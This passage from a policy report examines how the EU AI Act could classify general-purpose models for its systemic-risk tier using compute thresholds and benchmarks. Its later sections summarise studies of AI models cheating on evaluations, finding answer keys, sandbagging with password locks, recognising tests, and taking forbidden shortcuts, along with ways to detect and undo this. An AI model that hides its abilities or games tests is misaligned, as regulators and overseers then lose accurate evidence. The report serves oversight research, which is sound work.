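The EU's compute presumption, by contrast, does not lapse automatically as other models advance. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU's fixed threshold. The presumption will continue to apply to GPT-4 unless OpenAI rebuts it or the Commission raises the threshold.

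### The choice of reference model

Here is how the outcome for the 33 models in the Joint Research Centre's trial changes with the model whose capability score serves as the cut-off:

| Reference model | Its score | Models in the tier | Developers of those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 6 | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 | The same four and Alibaba |
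| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 11 | The same five and Mistral |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini as the reference model adds only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large. Mistral is a French company, and France had already pressed for a higher compute threshold. The regulator should therefore expect similar pressure over the choice of reference model. It could reduce that pressure by publishing its method for choosing the model before it has the scores.

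GPT-4o was only an example of a cut-off from February 2025. By July, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. Neither is in the table, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, can serve as a rough substitute. If it set the cut-off, seven of the nine models would leave the tier, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They also suggest that the cut-off should separate the weakest of the most advanced models from the strongest of the rest. This works best where the gap between scores is wide. The widest gap among the 11 models in the table runs from 1.34 to 1.78. A cut-off in the middle of that gap would put six models in the tier. The same error that would lift Mistral Large over GPT-4o's score one time in three would move either of the models next to the gap across this cut-off only about one time in 20. But the next release could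 fall inside the gap, so the regulator would have to look for a new gap at each review.

### The proposal to move to 10^26 FLOP

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would spread the regulator's evaluators too thinly. But they say 10^25 may be reasonable if the regulator wants to cover a broader range of models.

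A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would meet their target of the 10 to 20 most advanced models for only part of 2026. Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only two of the 25 with a compute estimate are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The forecasts discussed below put the number of models above 10^26 at about 7 by the end of 2025, which is too few, and 24 a year later, which is too many.

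A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also miss some of the best models. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-4.5 would have fallen below the threshold, and so would GPT-5, which probably took less compute. A regulator could accept this if models could also enter the tier through benchmarks. It would then need two compute thresholds. Models above the lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, would take the benchmarks, and models above the higher one would be presumed to belong in the tier without benchmark results.

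Growing training runs are a reason to raise the threshold over time, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Limited staff, society's adaptation, and evaluations that keep finding little risk in the models covered are further reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, after using the law's other mechanisms. A lower threshold would bring in many old models, and the regulator might have to add a condition, such as a development date, to keep them out.

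### Fixed and relative thresholds

A regulator could tie the threshold to the largest known training run instead of choosing a new number each time. Erben and colleagues discuss setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. The threshold would then keep up with growing training runs without a new decision, but it could also move abruptly.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run can rise abruptly, as it would have with Grok-3. Before Grok-3's release in February 2025, the largest run with an estimate on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25. Another company's planned run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have gone from four times the threshold to less than half of it.

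Erben and colleagues also warn that leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose and when. For example, a company could lift the threshold above its own smaller models by announcing a very large run. They suggest using the overall trend in leading training runs to make the threshold more stable. A relative threshold still would not account for better algorithms.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe another version. The regulator would set the threshold based on the largest model at the start of a three-month period and apply it to every model trained in that period. Providers would at least have a fixed threshold for three months, although a large training run usually takes two to six months.

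### How many models each threshold would catch

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each of several thresholds. They first project the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. They then assume that developers use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. Finally, they divide the training compute between large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, and the table gives their median results.

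| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total so far | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total so far | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

The fixed-threshold rows are running totals, while the last row counts only new models, so they can't be compared directly. Subtracting the 2027 medians from the 2028 medians suggests about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 and 34 above 10^26, compared with 15 for the relative threshold. The workload grows every year under a fixed threshold but stays roughly constant under the relative one.

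That stability depends on the largest training runs continuing to grow. Kumar and Manning set the largest run of 2024 at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is smaller than Gemini 1.0 Ultra's the year before, and they estimate that 31 models fall within a factor of ten of it. If growth stalled again, more models would be close in size to the largest run, and the workload could double.

They tested the method on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% ranges. They had used data from the same years to build the model, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would give. Their source, Epoch AI's database of notable models, also leaves out many smaller models, so the medians are probably too low.

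The forecasts do not directly give the number of models in the EU's upper tier. Companies might not offer some models in the EU, and video generators might not count as general-purpose. But companies that modify an existing model could add to the total.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, reached similar results with a different method. It forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is about 10 if investment stalls and 80 if it booms. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because they share a base, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

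Erben and colleagues' forecast for 10^25 FLOP is far less certain. It ranges from 25 to 2,007 models across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

Epoch AI's list, which stops around mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI found another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but could not rule out. These counts fit Kumar and Manning's range of 32 to 64 for the end of 2025, but they are too old to test the forecasts for 2026.

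### An update cycle

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a review every six months. At each review, the regulator would replace saturated benchmarks, adjust the cut-off, revise the testing instructions and decide which models enter or leave the tier. Erben and colleagues also suggest reviews twice a year for compute, but they lean towards a permanent expert body that can act between reviews. It would notice a sudden breakthrough sooner, build up expertise and keep companies from timing releases around known review dates, but providers would have less certainty.

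Replacing a benchmark changes every model's score, so the old cut-off no longer marks the same level of capability. For example, GPT-4o's simple average across four benchmarks is 63.8%. If the regulator replaced one of them, HumanEval, where GPT-4o scored 90.2%, with a harder test on which it scored 40%, the average would fall to 51.3%. Keeping the cut-off at 63.8% would then remove GPT-4o and probably many other models from the tier, though none had become less capable.

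The regulator can avoid this by running the old and new sets of tests on the same models and choosing the new cut-off that best reproduces the old classification. It should use several models close to the cut-off, because a single model might be unusually good or bad at the new tests. The regulator should decide whether to raise the standard only after this step. It will also need continued access to the comparison models. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are convenient for this because the developer cannot withdraw them.

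Models close to the cut-off could also enter and leave the tier at every review. To prevent this, the regulator could require a model to score below the cut-off at two reviews in a row before it leaves. That would keep some models in the tier six months longer than necessary, but their providers would not have to stop and restart their safety work.

The legal procedure may not finish before the next review is due. If the Commission adopted a delegated act in January and the full period for objections ran, the act might not enter into force until July, when the next review would be due. A full legislative change takes longer. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), and the regulation entered into force just over eight months later. At the usual rate, the largest training runs would have grown by a factor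 of 2.6 to 3 in that time.

A single delegated act could save time by setting out the method, including how to choose the reference model, and having the AI Office publish the resulting numbers every six months. It is unclear whether Article 51(3) allows this, since Parliament and the Council could not then object to the individual numbers. A faster procedure would help only if the Commission used it, and Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 it had still not committed to an update.

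### What providers can know before they train

Frequent updates make it harder for providers to plan. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer starts planning its computing infrastructure three to 12 months before training, and that training takes another two to six months. A project can therefore last five to 18 months, during which up to three six-monthly reviews could change the rules. To reduce the uncertainty, they propose publishing non-binding forecasts of the threshold and setting a minimum period between changes, with an exception for emergencies.

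Companies also need time to comply after a change. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Delays that long would not suit a tier threshold, because many of the models would be out of date before the duties began. A higher threshold could apply immediately, since it only releases providers from duties. A lower threshold or a new test would need notice, perhaps as long as a typical training run.

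Benchmark results come too late for this kind of planning, but a low compute gate partly helps because the developer would know before training whether its model has to take the tests. A developer whose forecast results are close to the cut-off could then plan for the upper tier. If the model scored below the cut-off, the developer would have done some safety work that the law did not require, which is a smaller problem than discovering after training that the model needed stronger security all along.

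The regulator could also promise to judge a model by the tests and cut-off in force when its developer commits chips to the main training run. The promise should expire, perhaps after 12 months, or companies could start runs early to keep an easier rule. It would be harder to apply to continuously trained models, which have no single starting date. For these, Erben and colleagues suggest counting from when the developer commits to a training plan that will exceed the compute threshold within a set period.

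## Running the tests so that results can be compared

A cut-off such as 0.99 works only if everyone measures a model's score the same way. Two teams can put the same model on opposite sides of the cut-off if they use different prompts, tools or limits on its thinking time. The regulator therefore has to publish a test protocol, which lists the settings for everyone who runs the tests.

### The settings to fix

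Hobbhahn and colleagues propose settings for all six of their benchmarks. On the four question-and-answer benchmarks, the model sees no worked examples and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The temperature is 1, which means the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, whereas at 0 it would always pick the most likely token. Evaluators run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs of each of the others. On the two agent benchmarks, the model gets a command line, Python and a code editor.

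These settings are deliberately modest. The regulator only needs to compare models, so elicitation (the prompts, tools and computing budget that bring out what a model can do) has to be reasonable and equal, not the best possible. A legal protocol would still have to fill several gaps:

| Setting | Proposal | What a legal protocol should add |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | None | The exact dated version |
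| Prompt | No examples; written-out reasoning | The wording, and how the software finds the final answer in a reply |
| Sampling | Temperature of 1 | The level of reasoning effort, where the provider offers several |
| Number of runs | One for MMLU-Pro, three for the other question-and-answer benchmarks | The number for agent benchmarks |
| Tools | Command line, Python and code editor for agents | Internet access, and what the model can carry over from one step to the next |
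| Token and time limits | None | A generous limit, and a rule for unfinished answers |
| Scoring | Each benchmark's own method | How to treat cheating and technical faults |
| Who runs the tests | The provider, possibly with the regulator's code | Which records the provider must hand over |

The first gap affects the cut-off, because the reference model's exact version is missing. The results table for the 33 models lists this model only as "gpt-4o", a name OpenAI has used for several versions, but gives version dates for some others, such as o3-mini (31 January 2025).

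Providers are best placed to run the tests, because they have the model and the EU's evaluation unit is small. The regulator could supply the test code in Inspect, an open-source testing framework that already covers the four question-and-answer benchmarks. Providers should submit the model's answer to every question as well as the percentage scores, so that the regulator can find technical faults without repeating the whole test.

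### Three results that depended on the set-up

DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66 in the trial, third from the bottom, while DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, scored 1.83. R1 reasons at length and kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. It got 14 of 198 GPQA-diamond questions right, while random guessing among the four options would get about 50.

A result far below the guessing rate almost always means the test has failed, so the protocol should require a new run. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, would also have required one, with 1.5% on GPQA-diamond and 2.7% on MMLU-Pro but 80.5% on HumanEval. Hobbhahn and colleagues name only R1 as a special case, though they suspected there were others. A check for scores below guessing would not have caught R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, which is well above that rate. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of answers that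 the token limit cut short, and raise the limit if that share exceeds, say, 1%.

The second example concerns the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules the model has to work out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

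The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the gap is 55 points, not 92. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how Sol's score also rose with a change of harness.

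A standard harness is better for ranking models, while the provider's own set-up is closer to what customers get. A regulator can use either if it tests the reference model in the same kind of set-up. It is safest to score models with the standard harness and individually examine any model whose provider's set-up would raise its score above the cut-off.

The third example is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on some of the tasks. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

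| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

With a cut-off at 16 hours, Sol would be out of the tier by the first method and in it by the other two. METR considers none of the figures robust. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. The protocol has to set how cheating is scored before anyone sees the results. A reasonable rule would count these attempts as failures, but require evaluators to repair the tasks and repeat them if scoring the attempts differently would change the model's tier.

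### How much of a score is luck

Even a perfect set-up leaves some sampling error, because a benchmark contains a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its result is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond, the standard error is √(0.439 × 0.561 / 198), or 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying it by the benchmark's weight in the score formula gives the effect on the capability score. The table assumes one run of each complete benchmark.

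| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o's result | Standard error | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 43.9% | 3.5 points | 0.12 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2% | 2.3 points | 0.05 |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 47.6% | 1.4 points | 0.03 |
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 | 73.5% | 0.4 points | 0.01 |
| All four | | | | 0.13 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared effects, so the largest effect, from GPQA-diamond, accounts for most of it. GPT-4o scored only 0.05 higher than Mistral Large, and that gap is less than half the error from GPQA-diamond alone. The 95% range around GPT-4o's score runs from about 0.74 to 1.24, which also includes the scores of Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o-mini.

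Averaging several runs of a test reduces the error from chance in the model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on two fifths of GPQA-diamond and a 10% chance on the rest. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points for one run and 3.0 for the average of three. No number of runs would bring it below 2.8.

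The trial probably used one run. Of the 33 published results on GPQA-diamond, 31 match a whole number of correct answers out of 198, which would be very unlikely if they were averages of three runs.

The choice of questions adds error because, under the AI Act, the tier depends on whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the 198 questions are only a sample of what models can do. If a legislator instead defined the tier as a certain score on exactly those questions, the only remaining error would come from random variation in the models' answers.

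Comparing two models question by question removes part of the error, because both face the same easy and hard questions. GPT-4o got 87 of the 198 right and Mistral Large 83, a difference of two percentage points. If their errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 5.0 points. But if GPT-4o alone answered 22 questions correctly, Mistral Large alone answered 18, and both were right or both wrong on the other 158, the standard error would depend almost entirely on the 40 questions where their results differed. It would be about √40 / 198, or 3.2 points. The two-point difference would still be too small to rank the models reliably, but a gap of seven points would now be convincing. The calculation needs each model's answers, which is another reason for providers to hand them over.

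### A rule for borderline scores

The sampling error suggests how wide a margin the regulator needs. With a cut-off of 0.99 and a margin of 0.2 on each side, a model whose true score is exactly at the cut-off would land above the margin about 6% of the time and below it equally often. The rule could have three steps:

1. A model that scores above 1.19 enters the tier, and one that scores below 0.79 stays out.
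2. A model in between takes more tests, with new questions of the same kind, and the regulator compares its answers with the reference model's question by question.
3. If the result is still unclear, the regulator decides by a fixed deadline, using evidence such as agent benchmarks and specialised safety tests.

In the trial, the margin would contain three models besides GPT-4o: Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o-mini. Using four times as many GPQA-diamond-style questions would reduce the error in the score from 0.13 to 0.08, and the regulator could then narrow the margin to about 0.13. If the scores stayed the same, GPT-4o-mini would clearly fall outside the margin, and the regulator would have to decide only on the other two. The extra questions would be expensive to write, since they have to challenge experts, but the regulator could use them for every borderline model until the questions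 became public.

The regulator should fix the number of repeats in advance and average all the results. Otherwise a provider could keep repeating the test until its model scored low enough. A model whose true score is 0.1 above the cut-off will score below it on a single test about one time in five, and on at least one of three independent tests about half the time.

Someone also has to decide which duties apply while a case is open. The EU keeps duties in force by default while it considers a rebuttal. The same default would suit borderline scores if missed models do more harm than a few months of needless safety work.

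### The order of the tests

One notification cannot cover tests that become possible at different times. Erben and colleagues propose a first notification when the provider has settled how much compute the model will get, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final. The tests fit into that sequence as follows:

| Time | What the provider knows | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before training | Number and type of chips, expected utilisation, planned duration | Compute estimate and first notification |
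| During training, usually two to six months | Actual compute so far, results of early versions | Updated estimate and forecast benchmark results |
| End of training | Final compute for the run | Second notification and a trial run of the benchmarks |
| Model final, before release | The version that customers will get | Official benchmark run and third notification |
| Every month after release | Number of users | Report on reach |

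The study gives inconsistent figures for the first date: three to four weeks before training in one recommendation, one to three weeks elsewhere in the summary, and a few days to two weeks in the main text. A law would work better if it tied this date to an event, such as the commitment of chips to the run, instead of a number of weeks. Article 52 already uses an event, but providers have up to two weeks after they know that the model will reach the threshold. A provider that became certain ten days before training could therefore notify the Commission four days after training began. That is late to influence the plan, but the regulator would still have months to prepare its tests.

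Erben and colleagues mention that regulators could also use the early notifications to ask providers to predict later test results from early ones. A large error would show that the provider does not understand how its model is developing, and the regulator could respond with extra requirements.

The official benchmark run has to use the final version of the model, because further training after the main training run can change the score considerably. The six benchmarks could take one person up to 18 working days, so the provider should set aside about four weeks or run them in parallel. Release can come before a public launch, because the European Commission considers a model to be on the market once a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

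### When a modified model needs new tests

A test result applies to one version of a model, but providers often change their models after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. This makes sense for safety duties, which then continue without a break. But if a test battery followed the same rule, a model could score low at first and then improve for a year without being tested again.

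When another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original was in the upper tier, the modified model is presumed to belong there too. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original's compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. If the original took 10^26 FLOP but this was not disclosed, the fallback threshold is a tenth of the normal one.

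The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning stays below the one-third threshold, and the guidelines say few modifications currently exceed it. But the rule can miss modifications like the one that produced DeepSeek-R1. The training that gave R1 its reasoning ability took only about 25% as much compute as the base model, so another company could have made R1 from that base without reaching the threshold.

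The rule can also miss a model that crosses the compute threshold in two steps. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original. Erben and colleagues would require notification as soon as the combined total is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, in the Joint Research Centre's study of modified models, would measure the change in behaviour instead. They compare two methods. The first uses the four broad abilities from the categorisation study and adds up the changes in level:

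distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

If a modification raises two abilities by 0.1, leaves one unchanged and raises the last by 1.0, the distance is 1.2. The second method measures how often the two versions give the same answer, after allowing for chance:

agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose each version answers 60% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 36% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 5%, so they would be expected to agree on about 41%. If they actually agree on 80%, the result is (0.80 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.66. A value of 1 would mean identical answers.

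The two methods can give different results. A modified model may get different questions right but have the same overall abilities, or it may answer every easy question the same way but do much better at the next level of difficulty. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method because general-purpose models are defined by their wide range of tasks. They set no threshold for either method and consider that choice a policy decision.

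They are cautious about using compute as a substitute for these measurements because some fine-tuning methods achieve the same change with much less compute, and removing a skill is far easier than adding one. They suggest applying each common method to several models at different strengths, measuring the change in abilities, and setting a compute threshold only if compute predicts the change well. The Commission's figure of one third is based on an expectation that such a modification will change the model significantly, which these experiments would test directly.

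Whether a model counts as new is also a separate question from whether it needs new tests for the tier. The distance treats a loss of ability like a gain, but only a gain can lift a model over the cut-off. Astra's results show how much better tools and prompts can raise a score without modifying the model. A modification can also make a model more likely to help with dangerous tasks without changing its abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave measuring such tendencies to later work.

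With a battery of tests, it would be simpler to retest a model below the cut-off whenever its developer adds substantial training, a new reasoning mode or a better harness. A short rerun of GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, or whichever benchmarks have replaced them, would be enough at first. The full battery would be needed only if the new results brought the model within the margin. A model already in the tier would need no new classification test until the next review, though its provider would still have to reassess its risks.

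## Preventing developers and models from gaming the tests

Developers normally want high benchmark scores because customers and investors compare them. A tier with costly duties reverses this incentive for models near the cut-off, because their developers gain most by scoring just below it. A margin for borderline scores slightly lowers the score these developers would aim for but does not remove the incentive.

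### Whether reputation is enough

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to deter most attempts to game the tests. A developer could make the model itself worse, either on every benchmark or on the one that lowers the total score most, or it could test the model in a way that doesn't bring out its abilities. In both cases, they argue, customers would take the low score as a sign that the model is weak.

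That argument is persuasive for large drops, but a model near the cut-off needs only a small drop to fall below it. Qwen2.5-72B's score of 1.11 was 0.12 above the GPT-4o cut-off. A model with the same results would fall below the cut-off if it got eight more of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions wrong. That loss of four percentage points is barely more than the standard error of a single run, so customers would hardly notice it and a regulator could not tell it from chance.

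The argument also depends on customers seeing the same score as the regulator. A developer could report a configuration with little reasoning effort and few tools, then sell one with more of both. GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses differed by 37 points, so two honest results can be far apart. The developer would advertise the higher score, and its reputation would not suffer. Erben and colleagues also warn that, with benchmark thresholds, the model the regulator evaluates may not match the one the company deploys.

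Some differences between tested and sold versions are legitimate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Astra before release with its cyber classifiers (filters that block unauthorised attacks) switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers wanted to see what the model would attempt without them. A rule that the two versions must be identical would prevent such tests. A better rule would make providers submit every score they publish or show to customers, with the settings used, and have the regulator examine any model whose advertised score is above the cut-off.

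Reputation has even less effect on a company that uses its model mainly for its own work, because it has no customers to disappoint.

### Where each test is weak

Erben and colleagues worry that developers might report too little compute for a training run or not report the run at all. Developers can also exploit ambiguities in the counting rules without lying. The Commission's guidelines have resolved some of these. They count the compute used to generate synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, whereas Erben and colleagues would leave it out. The count for a distilled or quantised model (quantising stores the parameters less precisely) also includes the compute of the original, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains for the lower threshold,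 which defines general-purpose models. This makes it harder to keep a large model in-house and sell a small copy with a low count. Splitting the training between two companies remains a weak point because of the one-third rule for modified models.

Hobbhahn and colleagues consider weak elicitation unlikely on question-and-answer benchmarks, where the protocol fixes most settings. Agent benchmarks leave more choices open. Inspect's basic agent, for example, lacks good editing tools, so a provider could use this standard software, get a low score, and truthfully say that it had followed the instructions.

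A developer could train a model to do badly on the tested subjects while keeping its other abilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, but their ban would not cover similar questions. A model's score can also be misleadingly low by accident. A crude attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and the provider then reports a false score in good faith.

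**Contamination.** A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers have reached the model's training data. This usually raises scores, which puts some models in a stricter tier than they warrant and gives providers a reason to dispute any high result. Models can also find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key. AISI found that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures are lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed cases. Asking the models about their behaviour was a poor check, because they described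 it as wrong less than half the time.

Companies report their own user numbers and benefit when those numbers are low. They can undercount by leaving out people without accounts, by requiring a high minimum number of requests before someone counts as a user, or by splitting users among versions of a model.

### Models trained to hide their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors can catch sandbagging, which means scoring below true ability on purpose. A red team prepared five models. Two of them scored at least ten percentage points lower on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained any of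 the models.

| Stage | Blue team's methods | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reading transcripts, varying prompts, measuring signs of deception inside the model | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Second | Training the same five models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first stage, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have produced 2.5 correct answers on average. Taking measurements inside the models worked better than reading their answers, but distracting habits set off false alarms. Sandbaggers that had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers were especially hard to spot.

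Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance every time. Training it on other tests or training it to stop refusing did not work. The single example also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

This is a serious problem for someone trying to prove misconduct, but a smaller one for a regulator applying a tier threshold. The regulator needs the model's real score and can get it without establishing why the first score was low. To keep the comparison fair, the regulator would have to give the reference model the same training.

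The experiment covered only ten models, including those from a practice round, and a single blue team. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that hides its ability without having been trained to. But the red team trained the models to underperform, as a dishonest developer would.

Ryd and colleagues studied a situation regulators are likely to face, in which auditors have only weaker models to help them. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes how their red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. The blue team recovered 88% to 99% of the model's full performance by training it first on a weaker model's answers and then with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed because the model learned to produce convincing wrong answers.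 Training on ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99%, so a regulator may need only a few trustworthy examples.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might also underperform on the test, even if no one trained it to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

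Conversations written by Claude models looked more natural to every judge, so differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues could only partly correct this flaw. The study also measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that they think about it unprompted or act on it.

There is some evidence that models recognise tests without being prompted. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. A regulator cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal this, since the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

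Reasoning about being tested can change how a model behaves, though the effect varies, so a test could make a model look safer than it is. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that models took covert actions more often when researchers suppressed this reasoning and less often when they inserted it.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. The models' interpretation of the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts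 when they identified the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them a purpose, whether true or false, changed the results substantially. The test and real cases matched only roughly, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Other results are also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that behaviour changes little when reasoning models say they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor's behaviour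 barely changed.

Averaging more test runs cannot correct for a model that behaves differently when tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the result under test-like conditions minus the result in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the differential is −20 percentage points. Its rate in ordinary use is therefore 25%, above a 10% limit that it appeared to meet in testing. Estimating the differential requires realistic tasks without the usual signs of a test, and those signs become harder to remove as models improve.

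Nearly all this evidence concerns how models behave, not how well they answer science or mathematics questions. No commercial model in these experiments lowered its own general capability score to avoid regulation. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers it possible for models to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, either on human instructions or by their own choice. For the general benchmarks, gaming by developers is the more pressing concern today. Safety tests are already harder to rely on, and one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

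### Countermeasures and their costs

| Weakness | Countermeasure | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reported compute | Two independent estimates, checked against energy or cloud records | Cheap for the estimates; cloud records may require new legal powers |
| Undeclared training runs | Register of large chip clusters; identity checks on large cloud customers | Cooperation from countries outside the EU |
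| Weak elicitation | Rerun by the regulator, whose result prevails | Up to $1,000 and three working days per benchmark |
| Hidden skills | Brief training on correct answers before the rerun | Permission and technical access to train the model |
| Contaminated questions | Hidden test set | Experts have to keep writing new questions |
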